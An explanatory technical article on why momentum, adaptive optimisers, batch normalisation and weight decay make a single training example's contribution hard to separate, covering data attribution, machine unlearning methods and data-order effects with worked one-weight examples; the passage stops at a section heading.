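# Why momentum optimisers, batch normalisation and weight decay make the contribution of a single training point hard to decompose

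## What does it mean for one training example to have contributed to a model?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them over many thousands of small steps until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples, such as labelled photographs or passages of text. Two fields of research deal with the effect of a single example on the finished model. Training data attribution estimates that effect, and machine unlearning tries to remove it. Both are difficult because each training step starts from the weights that earlier steps produced, and the finished weights don't show which example caused which change. Momentum, adaptive step sizes, batch normalisation and weight decay, all standard parts of modern training, make one example's effect even harder to separate from the effects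 of the others.

### One step of training

Let $w$ be the list of all the network's weights. The loss $\ell_i(w)$ measures how badly the network does on example $i$, and training adjusts $w$ to reduce the average loss over the training examples. The gradient $\nabla \ell_i(w)$ has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss on example $i$ rises as that weight increases. A small enough step against the gradient therefore lowers that loss.

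Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes such a move for a few examples at a time. At step $t$ it takes a mini-batch of $B$ examples, averages their gradients and shifts the weights in the opposite direction:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i \in \text{batch } t} \nabla \ell_i(w_t)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the weights move in one step, and the change made in that step is called an update. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. The textbook chapter *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent*, from Dive into Deep Learning, describes an image classifier trained on 1.28 million photographs for 90 epochs in mini-batches of 256, which comes to 450,000 updates. Each photograph is used in 90 of those updates, each time alongside 255 others.

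The formula already makes one example's contribution hard to isolate, because it evaluates the gradient at $w_t$, which depends on every earlier batch. The same photograph produces a different gradient in the second epoch than in the first because the weights have changed in between, almost entirely in response to other photographs.

### What modern training adds

Few large models are trained with this simple rule. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls AdamW the de facto modern optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates). AdamW combines momentum, adaptive scaling and weight decay.

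Momentum updates the weights using a running total of gradients instead of the newest gradient alone. Each past gradient in the total is multiplied by a factor $\beta < 1$ at every step, so its influence fades. People use momentum because it evens out the noise between mini-batches and speeds up progress in directions where successive gradients point the same way.

Adam keeps two exponential moving averages for each weight, one of its gradients and one of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. This gives each weight its own step size, which helps when gradients differ greatly in size across the network.

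Batch normalisation shifts and rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and variance across the current mini-batch. It usually makes training faster and more stable, and it allows larger learning rates.

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In PyTorch's *AdamW* documentation, that fraction is $\eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the weight-decay setting. This shrinking keeps weights from growing large, and networks with smaller weights often do better on examples outside the training set.

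Several of these mechanisms store information besides the weights between training steps. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) catalogues this stored information. Momentum buffers, squared-gradient averages and step counters make up the optimiser state. A batch-normalisation layer also keeps running statistics, which are averages of the mean and variance collected during training and used afterwards in place of the mini-batch's own. Layer normalisation, a common alternative, works on each example separately and stores no such averages.

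### Three meanings of "contribution"

With a complete log of training, one could add up all the updates, or shares of updates, computed directly from a given example's gradient. That sum is the example's *recorded contribution*. At least one removal method is based on this idea. *Unrolling SGD* (Thudi, Deza and colleagues, 2021) describes "amnesiac machine learning", a proposal by Graves and co-workers to log every update and, when a deletion request arrives, reverse the ones that used the example.

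The *removal effect* of a training example is the difference between the trained model and the model that the same procedure would have produced without that example. The effect is *trajectory-specific* if the initial weights, the order of the data and all other randomness stay fixed. Even then, the definition must specify which updates omit the example. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, leave it out of a single update, then continue from the slightly altered weights with all later mini-batches unchanged. Another option is to leave it out of every epoch. *MAGIC* (2025) calls attribution "single-model" when it predicts how one particular model would respond to changes in its data, as opposed to how a learning algorithm would.

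How the training algorithm responds to an example is a separate question, because training is random. Changing the starting weights or the order of the same data gives a different network. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a training run as one draw from a distribution over possible models. It defines an example's influence as the difference between the distribution of models trained with the example and the distribution of models trained without it.

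These three quantities measure different things, as a photo collection containing the same picture twice shows. Training uses both copies, so the log records updates from both. But if either copy is deleted, the network still learns whatever there is to learn from the picture, because the other copy remains.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight $w$, which starts at 0, and two identical training examples, A and B. Each has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$, so both pull $w$ towards 1. The model is trained for ten epochs using plain SGD with $\eta = 0.5$ and one example per step, in the order A, B, A, B. The gradient is $w - 1$, so every step halves the remaining distance to 1. After 20 steps $w$ is 0.999999.

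| Quantity | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded contribution | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Removal effect, left out of all ten epochs | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Removal effect, left out of its first step only | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

A's recorded contribution is twice B's only because A came first in each pair. The recorded contributions add up to the total distance the weight moved, but they are useless for predicting the effect of removing an example. Subtracting A's recorded contribution from the final weight leaves 0.333, whereas a model trained without A would have ended at 0.999. The unchanged final weight would have been a much closer estimate.

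The removal effects don't add up. Removing A and B together keeps $w$ at 0, an effect of about 1, which is about five hundred times the sum of their separate effects. This also happens outside toy examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey of the field, report that a group of related training examples often has a much larger effect on a prediction than the sum of their individual effects. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) describes a small classification problem in which the points form clusters. Removing any one point from a cluster with several members did not move the boundary between the classes, and only a point that sat alone had a removal effect above zero.

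An example's contribution also depends on whether training includes similar examples and when they appear. Wang and colleagues describe a language model that trains on a text about quantum computing early on. If many similar texts follow, the early one has less influence on the final model; if it remains one of the few on its subject, more of its influence lasts. They also point out that two identical examples can have different trajectory-specific effects when they appear at different stages of training. In the one-weight model, the two copies have equal effects because every step halves the distance whatever the weight is, but this need not hold in real networks.

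The trajectory-specific effect can also be large when the distribution of outcomes does not change. For example, half of all training runs might label an ambiguous photograph "cat" and half "dog". If deleting some other example reversed the label in every run, the trajectory-specific effect would be as large as possible each time, but the labels would still be split evenly. Comparing only averages can also miss changes in the distribution. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. Ranking points by their effect on the average prediction put a different point first.

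Two studies can report different contributions for the same example without either being wrong. Rege (2026) argues in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* that disagreements in the data attribution literature usually come from different counterfactuals and seldom from the quality of the estimates. Rege studies systems that generate some of their own training data, such as those trained by reinforcement learning. Removing one observation from such a system changes its later training data, so one has to decide whether to hold that later data fixed. This choice doesn't arise when the dataset is fixed.

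### Unlearning and the retrained reference

*Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) credits Cao and Yang with introducing machine unlearning in 2015. In its original sense, unlearning means changing a trained model so that it resembles one trained without certain examples. The examples to remove form the forget set, and the rest form the retain set. The standard for judging the result is the *retrained reference*, a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Training such a model is also the obvious way to unlearn, but training a large model even once may take weeks and a great deal of hardware.

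Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state the standard definitions. Unlearning is *exact* if the models it produces have the same probability distribution as models retrained on the retain set. It is *approximate* if some chosen distance between the two distributions stays below a set tolerance. A popular version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation can reveal about any one record. It requires that, for every set $S$ of possible models,

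$$\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{retrained} \in S] + \delta,$$

and the same with "unlearned" and "retrained" exchanged. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the distributions are equal.

These definitions compare distributions, so comparing a single pair of weight lists cannot show whether unlearning was exact. Thudi and colleagues note that even retraining with the same starting weights and data order can produce different weights because of hardware rounding errors. They also distinguish between equal weights and equal outputs. Two networks can compute the same function with different weights, so a method may satisfy the definition for outputs but not for weights.

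A model may well still handle an example correctly after unlearning it. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, illustrate this with the example of removing two circles and a star from a dataset of shapes. A model retrained on the remaining data still classifies the removed circles correctly because plenty of circles remain, but it gets the removed star wrong because stars were scarce. Successful unlearning should reproduce both outcomes, so a procedure that made the model fail on the circles would have removed too much.

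Researchers disagree about what "unlearning" means. In work on language models, it often refers to suppressing a topic or a dangerous skill, regardless of which examples it came from. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term for a match with the retrained reference and find other names for the rest. Triantafillou and colleagues draw much the same distinction but propose the opposite labels, with "untraining" for the match and "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. The older sense, matching the retrained reference, is the relevant one for removing a single example.

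### Why people ask

Much of the early interest came from deletion requests. Privacy law in the European Union gives people a right to have their data erased, and a trained model may have memorised some of it. Copyright and licensing disputes now lead to similar demands. A person asking for deletion wants a model that behaves as if it had never seen their data, which favours defining contribution by comparison with a model retrained without that data rather than by the log.

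Bad data is another reason. Datasets contain wrong labels, and attackers sometimes plant poisoned examples to steer a model's predictions. An engineer tracing a fault in one deployed network needs the trajectory-specific effect. Attackers usually can't know the random seed in advance, so they craft examples that will be influential on average over many possible runs, as Hammoudeh and Lowd observe.

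People also ask this question because they want to pay for data. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, ask how to compensate patients whose records help to train a disease predictor. If payment followed removal effects, two patients with identical records would each earn next to nothing, even if losing both records would make the predictor much worse. Ghorbani and Zou instead use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what an example adds to each subset of the other examples. In the one-weight model it gives A and B half the credit each. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, prove a general version of this result for an idealised model with groups of interchangeable points, where the removal effect of every point is exactly zero and the Shapley value divides each group's worth equally among its points.

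The choice also affects the search for mislabelled examples. Ghorbani and Zou planted mislabelled examples in three datasets and inspected the data starting with the least valuable point. When they ranked points by Shapley value, they found the errors early in all three. Ranking by removal effect worked reasonably well for a simple logistic regression, but for the other two models it did about as well as inspecting examples at random.

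## How much of an example's contribution can be separated under plain gradient descent?

Plain SGD mixes the contributions of different examples even without momentum, batch normalisation or weight decay, as two training steps can show. In a model with one weight $w$ and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-x)^2$, the gradient is $w - x$, so each example pulls the weight towards its own value $x$. Training starts at $w = 0$ with learning rate $\eta = 0.5$ and uses one example per step, first $x = 4$ and then $x = 0$.

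| Step | Example | Gradient | Update | $w$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x = 4$ | −4 | +2 | 2 |
| 2 | $x = 0$ | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Training ends with the weight at 1. The recorded contribution of $x = 4$ is 2, and subtracting it leaves −1. But a run that skips the first step ends at 0, because the weight is already 0 when the run reaches $x = 0$, so the gradient is zero. The removal effect is therefore 1, and the subtracted estimate of −1 is as far from the correct weight of 0 as the original weight of 1 was.

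The discrepancy comes from the second row, where the update of −1 is logged under $x = 0$ because it comes from that example's gradient. That update would have been zero if $x = 4$ had not moved the weight first. The *direct effect* of $x = 4$ is its own update as it survives in the final weight, here +2. Its *indirect effect* is the change it caused in later gradients, here −1.

Reversing the order changes the result. With $x = 0$ first, the weight stays at 0 and then jumps to 2. Subtracting the recorded 2 now gives 0, the correct answer, because no later step depended on that update.

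### How later steps carry an effect forward

*Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) works out the general case of the trajectory-specific removal effect, in which the example is left out of every epoch. The gap $\delta_t$ is the real run's weights minus the counterfactual run's weights. If training uses the example only once, at step $s$, the gap is zero until then. Immediately after that step, it equals the example's share of the update, $u_s = -\tfrac{\eta}{B}\nabla\ell(w_s)$.

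From then on both runs process identical batches, but they evaluate the gradients at different weights. The Hessian $H_t$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on batch $t$, says how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. For a small gap, the two gradients therefore differ by about $H_t\delta_t$, and one step turns the gap into

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx \delta_t - \eta H_t \delta_t = (I - \eta H_t)\,\delta_t.$$

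Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which carries the old gap forward unchanged, and $-\eta H_t$ is the response of the later batch to finding the weights in a different place. Repeating this up to the final step gives

$$\delta_T \approx (I - \eta H_{T-1})\cdots(I - \eta H_{s+1})\,u_s.$$

In the two-step case the Hessian is 1, so the only factor is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, and $0.5 \times 2 = 1$.

What a factor does depends on the curvature $h$ of the later batch's loss in the direction of the gap:

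| Curvature | Factor $1 - \eta h$ | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| $h = 0$ | 1 | It persists |
| $0 < \eta h < 1$ | Between 0 and 1 | It shrinks |
| $\eta h = 1$ | 0 | It vanishes |
| $1 < \eta h < 2$ | Between −1 and 0 | It shrinks and changes sign |
| $h < 0$ or $\eta h > 2$ | Above 1 or below −1 | It grows |

These factors compound, so if $\eta h$ is 0.01 at every step, a thousand steps reduce an effect to about 0.00004 of its original size, while an effect in a perfectly flat direction does not shrink. An old example's remaining effect therefore tends to lie in directions that later examples do not constrain. Neural networks also have directions of negative curvature, where a small early difference can grow. With many weights, the Hessian spreads a change in one weight to others. The result then depends on the order of the later batches as well as their content, because matrix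 products generally depend on the order of their factors.

Wang and colleagues use the same product but rewrite it in terms of individual examples, approximating each Hessian with the gradients of the examples in its batch. With this approximation, an example's lasting effect equals its own update minus a correction for every later example, and each correction depends on how much the two examples' gradients overlap. These corrections explain why, in their quantum-computing illustration, many later texts on the same subject reduce the effect of an early one. Opposed gradients also reduce the effect under this approximation. In the two-step case, $x = 0$ pulled against $x = 4$ and halved its effect.

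For a quadratic loss like the one above, the Hessian is constant and the product is exact for an example used once. For other losses, the product is a first-order approximation. An exact factor would need the Hessian averaged along the line between the two runs' weights, which can't be computed without already knowing the counterfactual run's weights.

Deng and colleagues therefore call exact computation intractable for nonlinear models. However, Hara and colleagues point out that running SGD again without the example gives its effect exactly, apart from rounding. This takes one extra run per example, or a million runs for a million examples, so the difficulty is computing the effect without rerunning SGD.

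Theoretical results on the approximation's accuracy are mixed. For non-convex losses, which include those of neural networks, Hara and colleagues proved an error bound that grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps, even though their learning rate shrinks as training gets longer. Under similar learning rates and some further assumptions, Wang and colleagues later derived a bound that does not grow with the number of steps. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, the error rose with the learning rate and the number of remaining steps. A later section covers how well such estimates do on real networks.

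Training for several epochs adds another complication, because each example is used more than once. Hara and colleagues compute one product for each use and add the results. The Hessians in these products include the example's own curvature at its later uses, although the counterfactual run skips those uses. The resulting error is small in a batch of several hundred but can be large with one example per batch. For the identical examples A and B in the previous section, the summed products estimate the effect of removing A as about 0.00001, while the true value is 0.001.

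Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, turn the same estimate into a deletion method. They compute one correction vector per example in advance, so that removing an example later takes a single addition. They also prove that deleting several examples together gives the same result as deleting them one after another. This is convenient for handling deletion requests, but it is a property of the approximation. Real removal effects don't add up. For A and B, the two correction vectors sum to about 0.00002, while the true joint effect is almost 1. A and B are an extreme case, with a large learning rate and single-example batches, but in any network the approximation omits the same term, which is how much one example would have mattered if the other had also been removed.

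### One sum that subtracts and one that does not

Thudi and colleagues set out to find which part of an example's contribution is easy to remove. They assume a batch size of 1 and a constant learning rate, and they approximate every gradient by expanding around the initial weights $w_0$. After $t$ steps this gives

$$w_t \approx w_0 - \eta\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\nabla\ell_i(w_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} f(i),$$

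where $\ell_i$ is the loss on the example used at step $i$. The first sum takes every gradient at the same place, so the order of the examples makes no difference to it. Each example has its own term there, and anyone who has kept $w_0$ can recompute that term and take it out. Thudi and colleagues call this single-gradient unlearning. For an example used in $m$ epochs with batch size $b$, it adds $\tfrac{\eta m}{b}\nabla\ell(w_0)$ to the final weights.

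The second sum contains the interactions:

$$f(i) = -\eta H_i\Big(-\eta\sum_{j<i}\nabla\ell_j(w_0) + \sum_{j<i} f(j)\Big), \qquad f(0) = 0.$$

Here $H_i$ is the Hessian of example $i$ at $w_0$. The bracketed term is the total movement before step $i$, and multiplying it by $H_i$ gives the resulting change in that step's gradient. Because the bracketed term includes all the earlier $f(j)$, each interaction affects the later ones.

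In the two-step case, the gradients at $w_0 = 0$ are −4 and 0, so the first sum contributes +2. The second sum has one term, $f(1) = -0.5 \times 2 = -1$. Together they give the correct final weight of 1. Single-gradient unlearning removes only the +2 and gives −1, the same result as subtracting the logged update. Removing $f(1)$ as well would give 0.

Removing even the largest interaction terms, those proportional to $\eta^2$, would take about as much computation as training again if each step uses one example. Thudi and colleagues counted these terms. If the example comes at step $s$, its own Hessian multiplies the gradients of the $s$ examples before it, and the Hessians of the $t - 1 - s$ examples after it multiply its gradient, for a total of $t - 1$ Hessian-vector products. Software can compute such a product without building the whole Hessian, but each one still takes at least as much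 computation as a gradient. The count covers only one use of the example and leaves out all the higher-order terms.

Qiao and colleagues avoid this computation at deletion time by doing it in advance. Their method stores a vector for every training example, with one entry per model weight, and the advance computation grows with the square of the number of examples.

Since single-gradient unlearning leaves the second sum in place, Thudi and colleagues wanted a cheap measure of how much damage that does. They define the *unlearning error* as

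$$e = \eta^2\,\frac{\lVert w_t - w_0\rVert}{t}\,\sigma_{\text{avg}}\,\frac{t^2 - t}{2}.$$

The distance $\lVert w_t - w_0\rVert$ is how far training moved the weights overall, and $\sigma_{\text{avg}}$ is the average over the steps of the Hessian's largest singular value, which measures the loss's strongest curvature. At a fixed distance and curvature, $e$ is proportional to $t - 1$. It is zero after one step or when the loss has no curvature.

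The size of $e$ is a poor estimate of the error from subtraction. In the two-step case, $e$ is 0.125, but subtraction is off by 1. One reason is that the derivation substitutes the distance travelled for a sum of gradients, and these differ by a factor of $\eta$. The measure is more useful for comparing training set-ups. Across 160 set-ups on two image datasets, Thudi and colleagues compared $e$ with the distance between the unlearned weights and the weights from retraining without one early batch. The correlations were 0.90 and 0.88.

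Adding a penalty on the spread of the network's outputs also reduced the error, because it kept the weights closer to where they started. For a small language model fine-tuned on film reviews, one setting of the penalty cut the distance to the retrained weights from 4.35 to 0.57, with accuracy still at 92%. So the amount of entanglement depends partly on how the network is trained. These experiments left out momentum, Adam, learning-rate schedules and data augmentation because the derivation does not cover them.

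### Undoing the logged updates

*Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) proposes amnesiac unlearning, the log-and-reverse method mentioned in the previous section. The log records which examples were in each batch and the update each batch produced.

The two-step case shows that reversing logged updates does not always reproduce retraining, and Graves and colleagues do not claim that it does. They note that undoing the second of three batches does not give the model that the other two would have produced, because the third update would have been different. They argue that the discrepancy stays small when few batches are involved.

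The method also removes too much in another way, because it subtracts the updates from whole batches, including the contributions of the other examples in them. In the photograph classifier from the previous section, deleting one picture would undo 90 of the 450,000 updates, each of which also includes contributions from 255 other pictures. Deleting fifty pictures could undo 1% of all updates. Graves and colleagues found that accuracy stayed close to its original level until about 1% of updates were removed, then fell quickly, although a little further training restored it.

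Their tests measured accuracy and resistance to attacks that try to extract information about the training data, but not how close the result is to a retrained model. For the baseline they call naive retraining, they kept training the existing network on the remaining data instead of training a new one from scratch. Thudi and colleagues did compare amnesiac unlearning with retraining, and found that the distance between the resulting weights correlated with $e$, at 0.91 and 0.81 on the same two datasets. The logged gradients are more accurate than gradients taken at $w_0$, but subtracting them still leaves the indirect effects in place.

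A full log is hard to store because it holds one vector the size of the model for every training step. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) adds that developers have to set up the log before training begins, and mentions no known use of the method on a large language model.

### Working without a log

Many unlearning methods for language models use no record of training. They start from the finished weights and follow gradients computed on the forget set, often in the direction that raises the loss on those examples. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that this cannot work for every training order.

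In the two-step case, the model ends at 1 if trained in the order 4, 0 and at 2 if trained in the order 0, 4. Without $x = 4$, it would have ended at 0 either way. One uphill step on the loss of $x = 4$, with the same $\eta$, moves the first model to −0.5 and the second to 1. The gap between them grows from 1 to 1.5, so the same rule can't bring both to 0.

Yu and colleagues prove a general version for linear regression trained in two stages. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the difference between two models by $I - \eta H$, and each step of gradient ascent multiplies it by $I + \eta H$, where $H$ is now the Hessian on the forget set. During ascent, the difference therefore grows exponentially in the directions that the forget set constrains. After enough steps, at least one of the two models must be far from the retrained reference.

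They then fine-tuned language models with 1 to 14 billion weights on the same four datasets, changing only the position of the dataset to forget in the training order. After identical unlearning, the drop in accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems varied by more than 20% between orders. Forgetting was usually slowest when the dataset had come last. The proof means that no single fixed procedure of this kind can succeed on every model using only the finished weights and the forget set. It does not rule out methods that use the retained data or prepare for deletion during training.

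### When subtraction is exact

Subtracting an example's recorded updates correctly removes its contribution if every later gradient would have been the same without that example. This is true when the example appears only in the last step, because there are no later gradients.

Contributions can also be separated exactly when the loss is linear in the weights. If the loss is $-xw$, the gradient is $-x$ at every weight, so the final weight is the starting weight plus $\eta$ times the sum of the $x$ values. Subtracting $\eta x$ for one example removes its contribution. A linear model doesn't necessarily meet this condition; the model in the two-step case is linear, but its squared loss is curved. A linear loss also has no minimum, so it is of little use for training. But brief fine-tuning with small steps can come close to the linear case. If $\eta h$ is 0.0001 and an example has 100 steps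 after it, about 99% of its update survives, so subtracting the whole update is wrong by only about 1%.

Subtraction also works when later losses are flat in the directions in which the example moved the weights. For instance, two examples that affect entirely separate weights do not interact.

Another way to make deletion exact is to avoid gradient steps. The weight that minimises the total loss on 4 and 0 is their mean, 2, which can be computed from a stored sum of 4 and a count of 2. Deleting $x = 4$ leaves a sum of 0 and a count of 1, so the new mean is 0, exactly the result of recalculating from the remaining example. This method subtracts the example from the stored sums, then solves for the weight again, which accounts for the interactions between examples.

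Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, apply this idea to image classifiers. They fix the features before seeing any data and fit only a final linear layer, using a formula that depends on the examples through two sums. In 2,400 deletion requests, subtracting the deleted examples' terms and solving again matched full retraining up to rounding error. The method sacrifices accuracy, reaching only 49% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Features from a pretrained network raised accuracy to 98%, but deletion was then exact only for the data used to fit the final layer. The contributions of the pretrained network's own training examples remained mixed together in its weights, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer no low-computation method of exact deletion for networks trained by gradient descent.

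## How does momentum carry an example's gradient into later steps?

Under plain SGD, an example's gradient moves the weights once, in the step that uses the example. Under momentum it moves them again in every later step, by a shrinking amount. The standard version is the heavy-ball method, which *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (2018) traces to Polyak in 1964. The optimiser keeps a buffer $m$ with one entry per weight, and each step computes

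$$m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta m_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the current batch. The buffer starts at zero, and $\beta$, often 0.9, is the fraction of the old buffer that survives each step.

Running the two-step case from the previous section for more steps shows the consequences. The model again has one weight that starts at 0, $\eta$ is 0.5, and the first step uses $x = 4$. Now $\beta$ is 0.5, and every later step uses $x = 0$. If the run skips the first step, the weight stays at 0 and the buffer stays empty, so the weight in each row below is also the trajectory-specific removal effect of $x = 4$.

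| Step | Example | Gradient | Buffer | Weight | Weight without momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x = 4$ | −4 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | $x = 0$ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | $x = 0$ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | $x = 0$ | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5 | $x = 0$ | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.125 |

In the second step, half of the first gradient is still in the buffer and pushes the weight up by 1, while the new gradient pushes it down by 1. The logged update for this step would be zero, although both examples contributed to it.

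After the fourth step the weight is exactly where it would have been without $x = 4$, but the buffers still differ by 2, so comparing only the weights would miss the example's remaining effect. The fifth step moves the weight to −0.5 even though the gradient at that step is zero. From then on, the effect changes sign and shrinks to a quarter of its size every four steps, whereas four steps without momentum shrink it to a sixteenth.

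Larger steps cause some of the difference. With $\beta = 0.5$, each gradient eventually counts $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$ times. If we halve $\eta$ to compensate, the effect runs 1, 1.25, 1.06, 0.70, 0.35. It still peaks one step late, and it turns negative at the seventh step.

### How much of a gradient has arrived

Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, works out how much each gradient counts by the end of a window of $K$ steps. The formula is simplest for a buffer that averages, $m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)g_t$. A gradient that enters at step $r$ counts $1-\beta$ in that step, $\beta(1-\beta)$ in the next, and so on until step $K$. The total is

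$$(1-\beta)\left(1 + \beta + \dots + \beta^{K-r}\right) = 1 - \beta^{K-r+1}.$$

For the heavy-ball buffer, which adds the whole gradient, the result is the same divided by $1-\beta$.

In the table, the first gradient therefore counts $(1 - 0.5^5)/0.5 = 1.9375$ times over the five steps. Multiplying this by $\eta = 0.5$ and the gradient's size of 4 gives a recorded contribution of 3.875. The removal effect is −0.5, so the indirect effect is −4.375. Subtracting the recorded contribution from the final weight would give −4.375, but the right answer is 0. Without momentum, the same subtraction after five steps would give −1.875.

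At the more usual $\beta = 0.9$, the last gradient in a window has received only 0.1 of its total weight by the end of the window, the tenth from the end 0.65 and the 44th from the end 0.99. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, in their survey of training memory, express the same decay as a half-life of $\log 0.5/\log\beta$, which is between six and seven steps for $\beta = 0.9$ and about 69 for $\beta = 0.99$. *SPAM* (2025), which studies gradient spikes in language-model training, illustrates the decay by adding a spike of size 10 to a sequence of sampled gradients. The momentum average took about 50 steps to recover.

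AdamW uses the averaging buffer too, but divides it by $1 - \beta^{s}$, where $s$ is the number of steps so far, to correct for the buffer starting at zero. Sweeney calculates the weights for a 16-step window that begins after 100 steps, with $\beta = 0.9$ and Adam's squared-gradient scaling held fixed. The weights fall from 0.815 for the first gradient to 0.100 for the last. After 100 steps the correction has almost no effect, and both weights match $1 - \beta^{K-r+1}$. The correction matters much more at the start of training, where Sweeney's formula gives the first gradient a weight of about 2.8 over the first 16 steps. However, Adam's scaling also changes fastest there, so holding it fixed is least realistic.

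For most examples, the position effect is gone by the end of a long run. In the photograph classifier with 450,000 updates, $\beta = 0.9$ would leave only the last 43 gradients with less than 99% of their full weight. An example from the middle of training has a negligible amount left in the buffer, so its direct push is the same as under plain SGD with a suitably larger learning rate, but spread over a few dozen steps.

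Slower buffers would extend this period. Pagliardini, Ablin and Grangier (2024), in *The AdEMAMix Optimizer*, added a second, slower average of gradients to Adam and found that gradients can stay useful for tens of thousands of steps. A language model with 1.3 billion weights, trained this way on 101 billion tokens (pieces of text), did about as well as one trained with AdamW on 197 billion. Models trained with the second average also forgot earlier data more slowly. With $\beta = 0.9999$ the half-life is about 6,900 steps, so a run could end with a substantial part of many examples' gradients still in the buffer.

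### Reordering the same data

Unequal weights make the order of the data matter more. Suppose a run again starts at $w = 0$ and has two steps, one with $x = 4$ and one with $x = 0$. Under plain SGD, the order 4, 0 ends at $4\eta - 4\eta^2$ and the order 0, 4 ends at $4\eta$. The difference, $4\eta^2$, is the indirect effect of $x = 4$ when it comes first. With a heavy-ball buffer, the order 4, 0 ends at $4\eta + 4\beta\eta - 4\eta^2$, because the second step applies the gradient from $x = 4$ again, scaled by $\beta$. The order 0, 4 still ends at $4\eta$, so the difference becomes $4\beta\eta - 4\eta^2$.

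For $\eta = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the order of the two examples changes the result by 0.0004 without momentum and 0.0196 with it. Halving $\eta$ would cut the first number to a quarter but the second only to about half. (At $\eta = 0.5$, the two terms happen to cancel and both orders end at 2.)

Sweeney proves more broadly that reordering the same batches within a short window changes the weights at the end of it by an amount of order $\eta^2$ under plain SGD and, in general, of order $\eta$ when the optimiser has a buffer with fixed $\beta$. The experiments used LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices and keeps a language model's original weights fixed. Sweeney trained on eight batches from one kind of text followed by eight from another, then compared the result with that of the opposite order. On Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights, the difference grew as $\eta^{0.998}$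 with momentum and as $\eta^{1.988}$ without it.

A further control kept the buffer but moved $\beta$ closer to 1 as $\eta$ fell, which evened out the weights within the window. The exponent went back to 1.960, so the unequal weights cause the change in exponent, rather than the buffer itself.

Sweeney also saved one partly fine-tuned Pythia-1B and its optimiser state, then replayed the same 16 batches from there in different orders. A displacement proportional to $\eta$ has a variance proportional to $\eta^2$, and one proportional to $\eta^2$ has a variance proportional to $\eta^4$. The measured variance scaled with $\eta$ to the power of 1.83 for AdamW, 2.00 for momentum and 4.00 for SGD.

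The formula predicted which orderings would give higher or lower results better than it predicted the size of the differences. In four AdamW set-ups with 64 orderings each, the correlation between prediction and result was between 0.75 and 0.98, but the fitted slopes were 0.62 to 0.80, where a perfect match would give 1. The formula also suits only short windows, because the coefficients of the curvature terms it neglects grow quickly as the window lengthens. The largest was 0.39 times the first-order coefficient for 16 steps, 8 times for 64 steps and 168 times for 256 steps.

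To test whether order matters in practice, Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B for 512 AdamW steps on two mixtures of mathematics and code, one 50/50 and one 70/30. Each mixture had 25 runs, which differed in how the data was shuffled. Pairing one run from each mixture gives 625 pairs, and the sign-change rate is the share of these in which the mixture with the worse average did better.

| Learning rate | Average gap in held-out loss | Standard deviation from shuffling | Sign-change rate |
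|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.00159 | 0.00111 | 16.5% |
| 0.0001 | 0.00083 | 0.00168 | 33.0% |
| 0.0002 | −0.00127 | 0.00422 | 43.7% |

At the highest learning rate, a comparison based on one run of each mixture is only slightly more reliable than chance. By Sweeney's formula for sample size, detecting the gap between the mixtures reliably would take about 170 runs per mixture, compared with about 8 at the lowest rate. But the gaps are tiny, and the 625 pairings are not independent, because they reuse the same 50 runs. Every run also used momentum, so the comparison measures how much shuffling matters under AdamW, but not how much of that effect is due to the momentum buffer.

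The first-order effect may not build up over a long run. Sweeney estimates that it could grow in proportion to the number of windows if the data always came in the same order, and to the square root of that number if each window were shuffled separately. Growth at either rate requires the displacement from each window to last until the end of training. Under plain momentum with nearly constant gradients, it doesn't, because the part of a gradient still in the buffer when one window closes reaches the weights in the next. After enough steps, $x = 4$ has moved the weight by $4\eta/(1-\beta)$ in either order, apart from the curvature terms that plain SGD also has.

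### Emptying the buffer partway through

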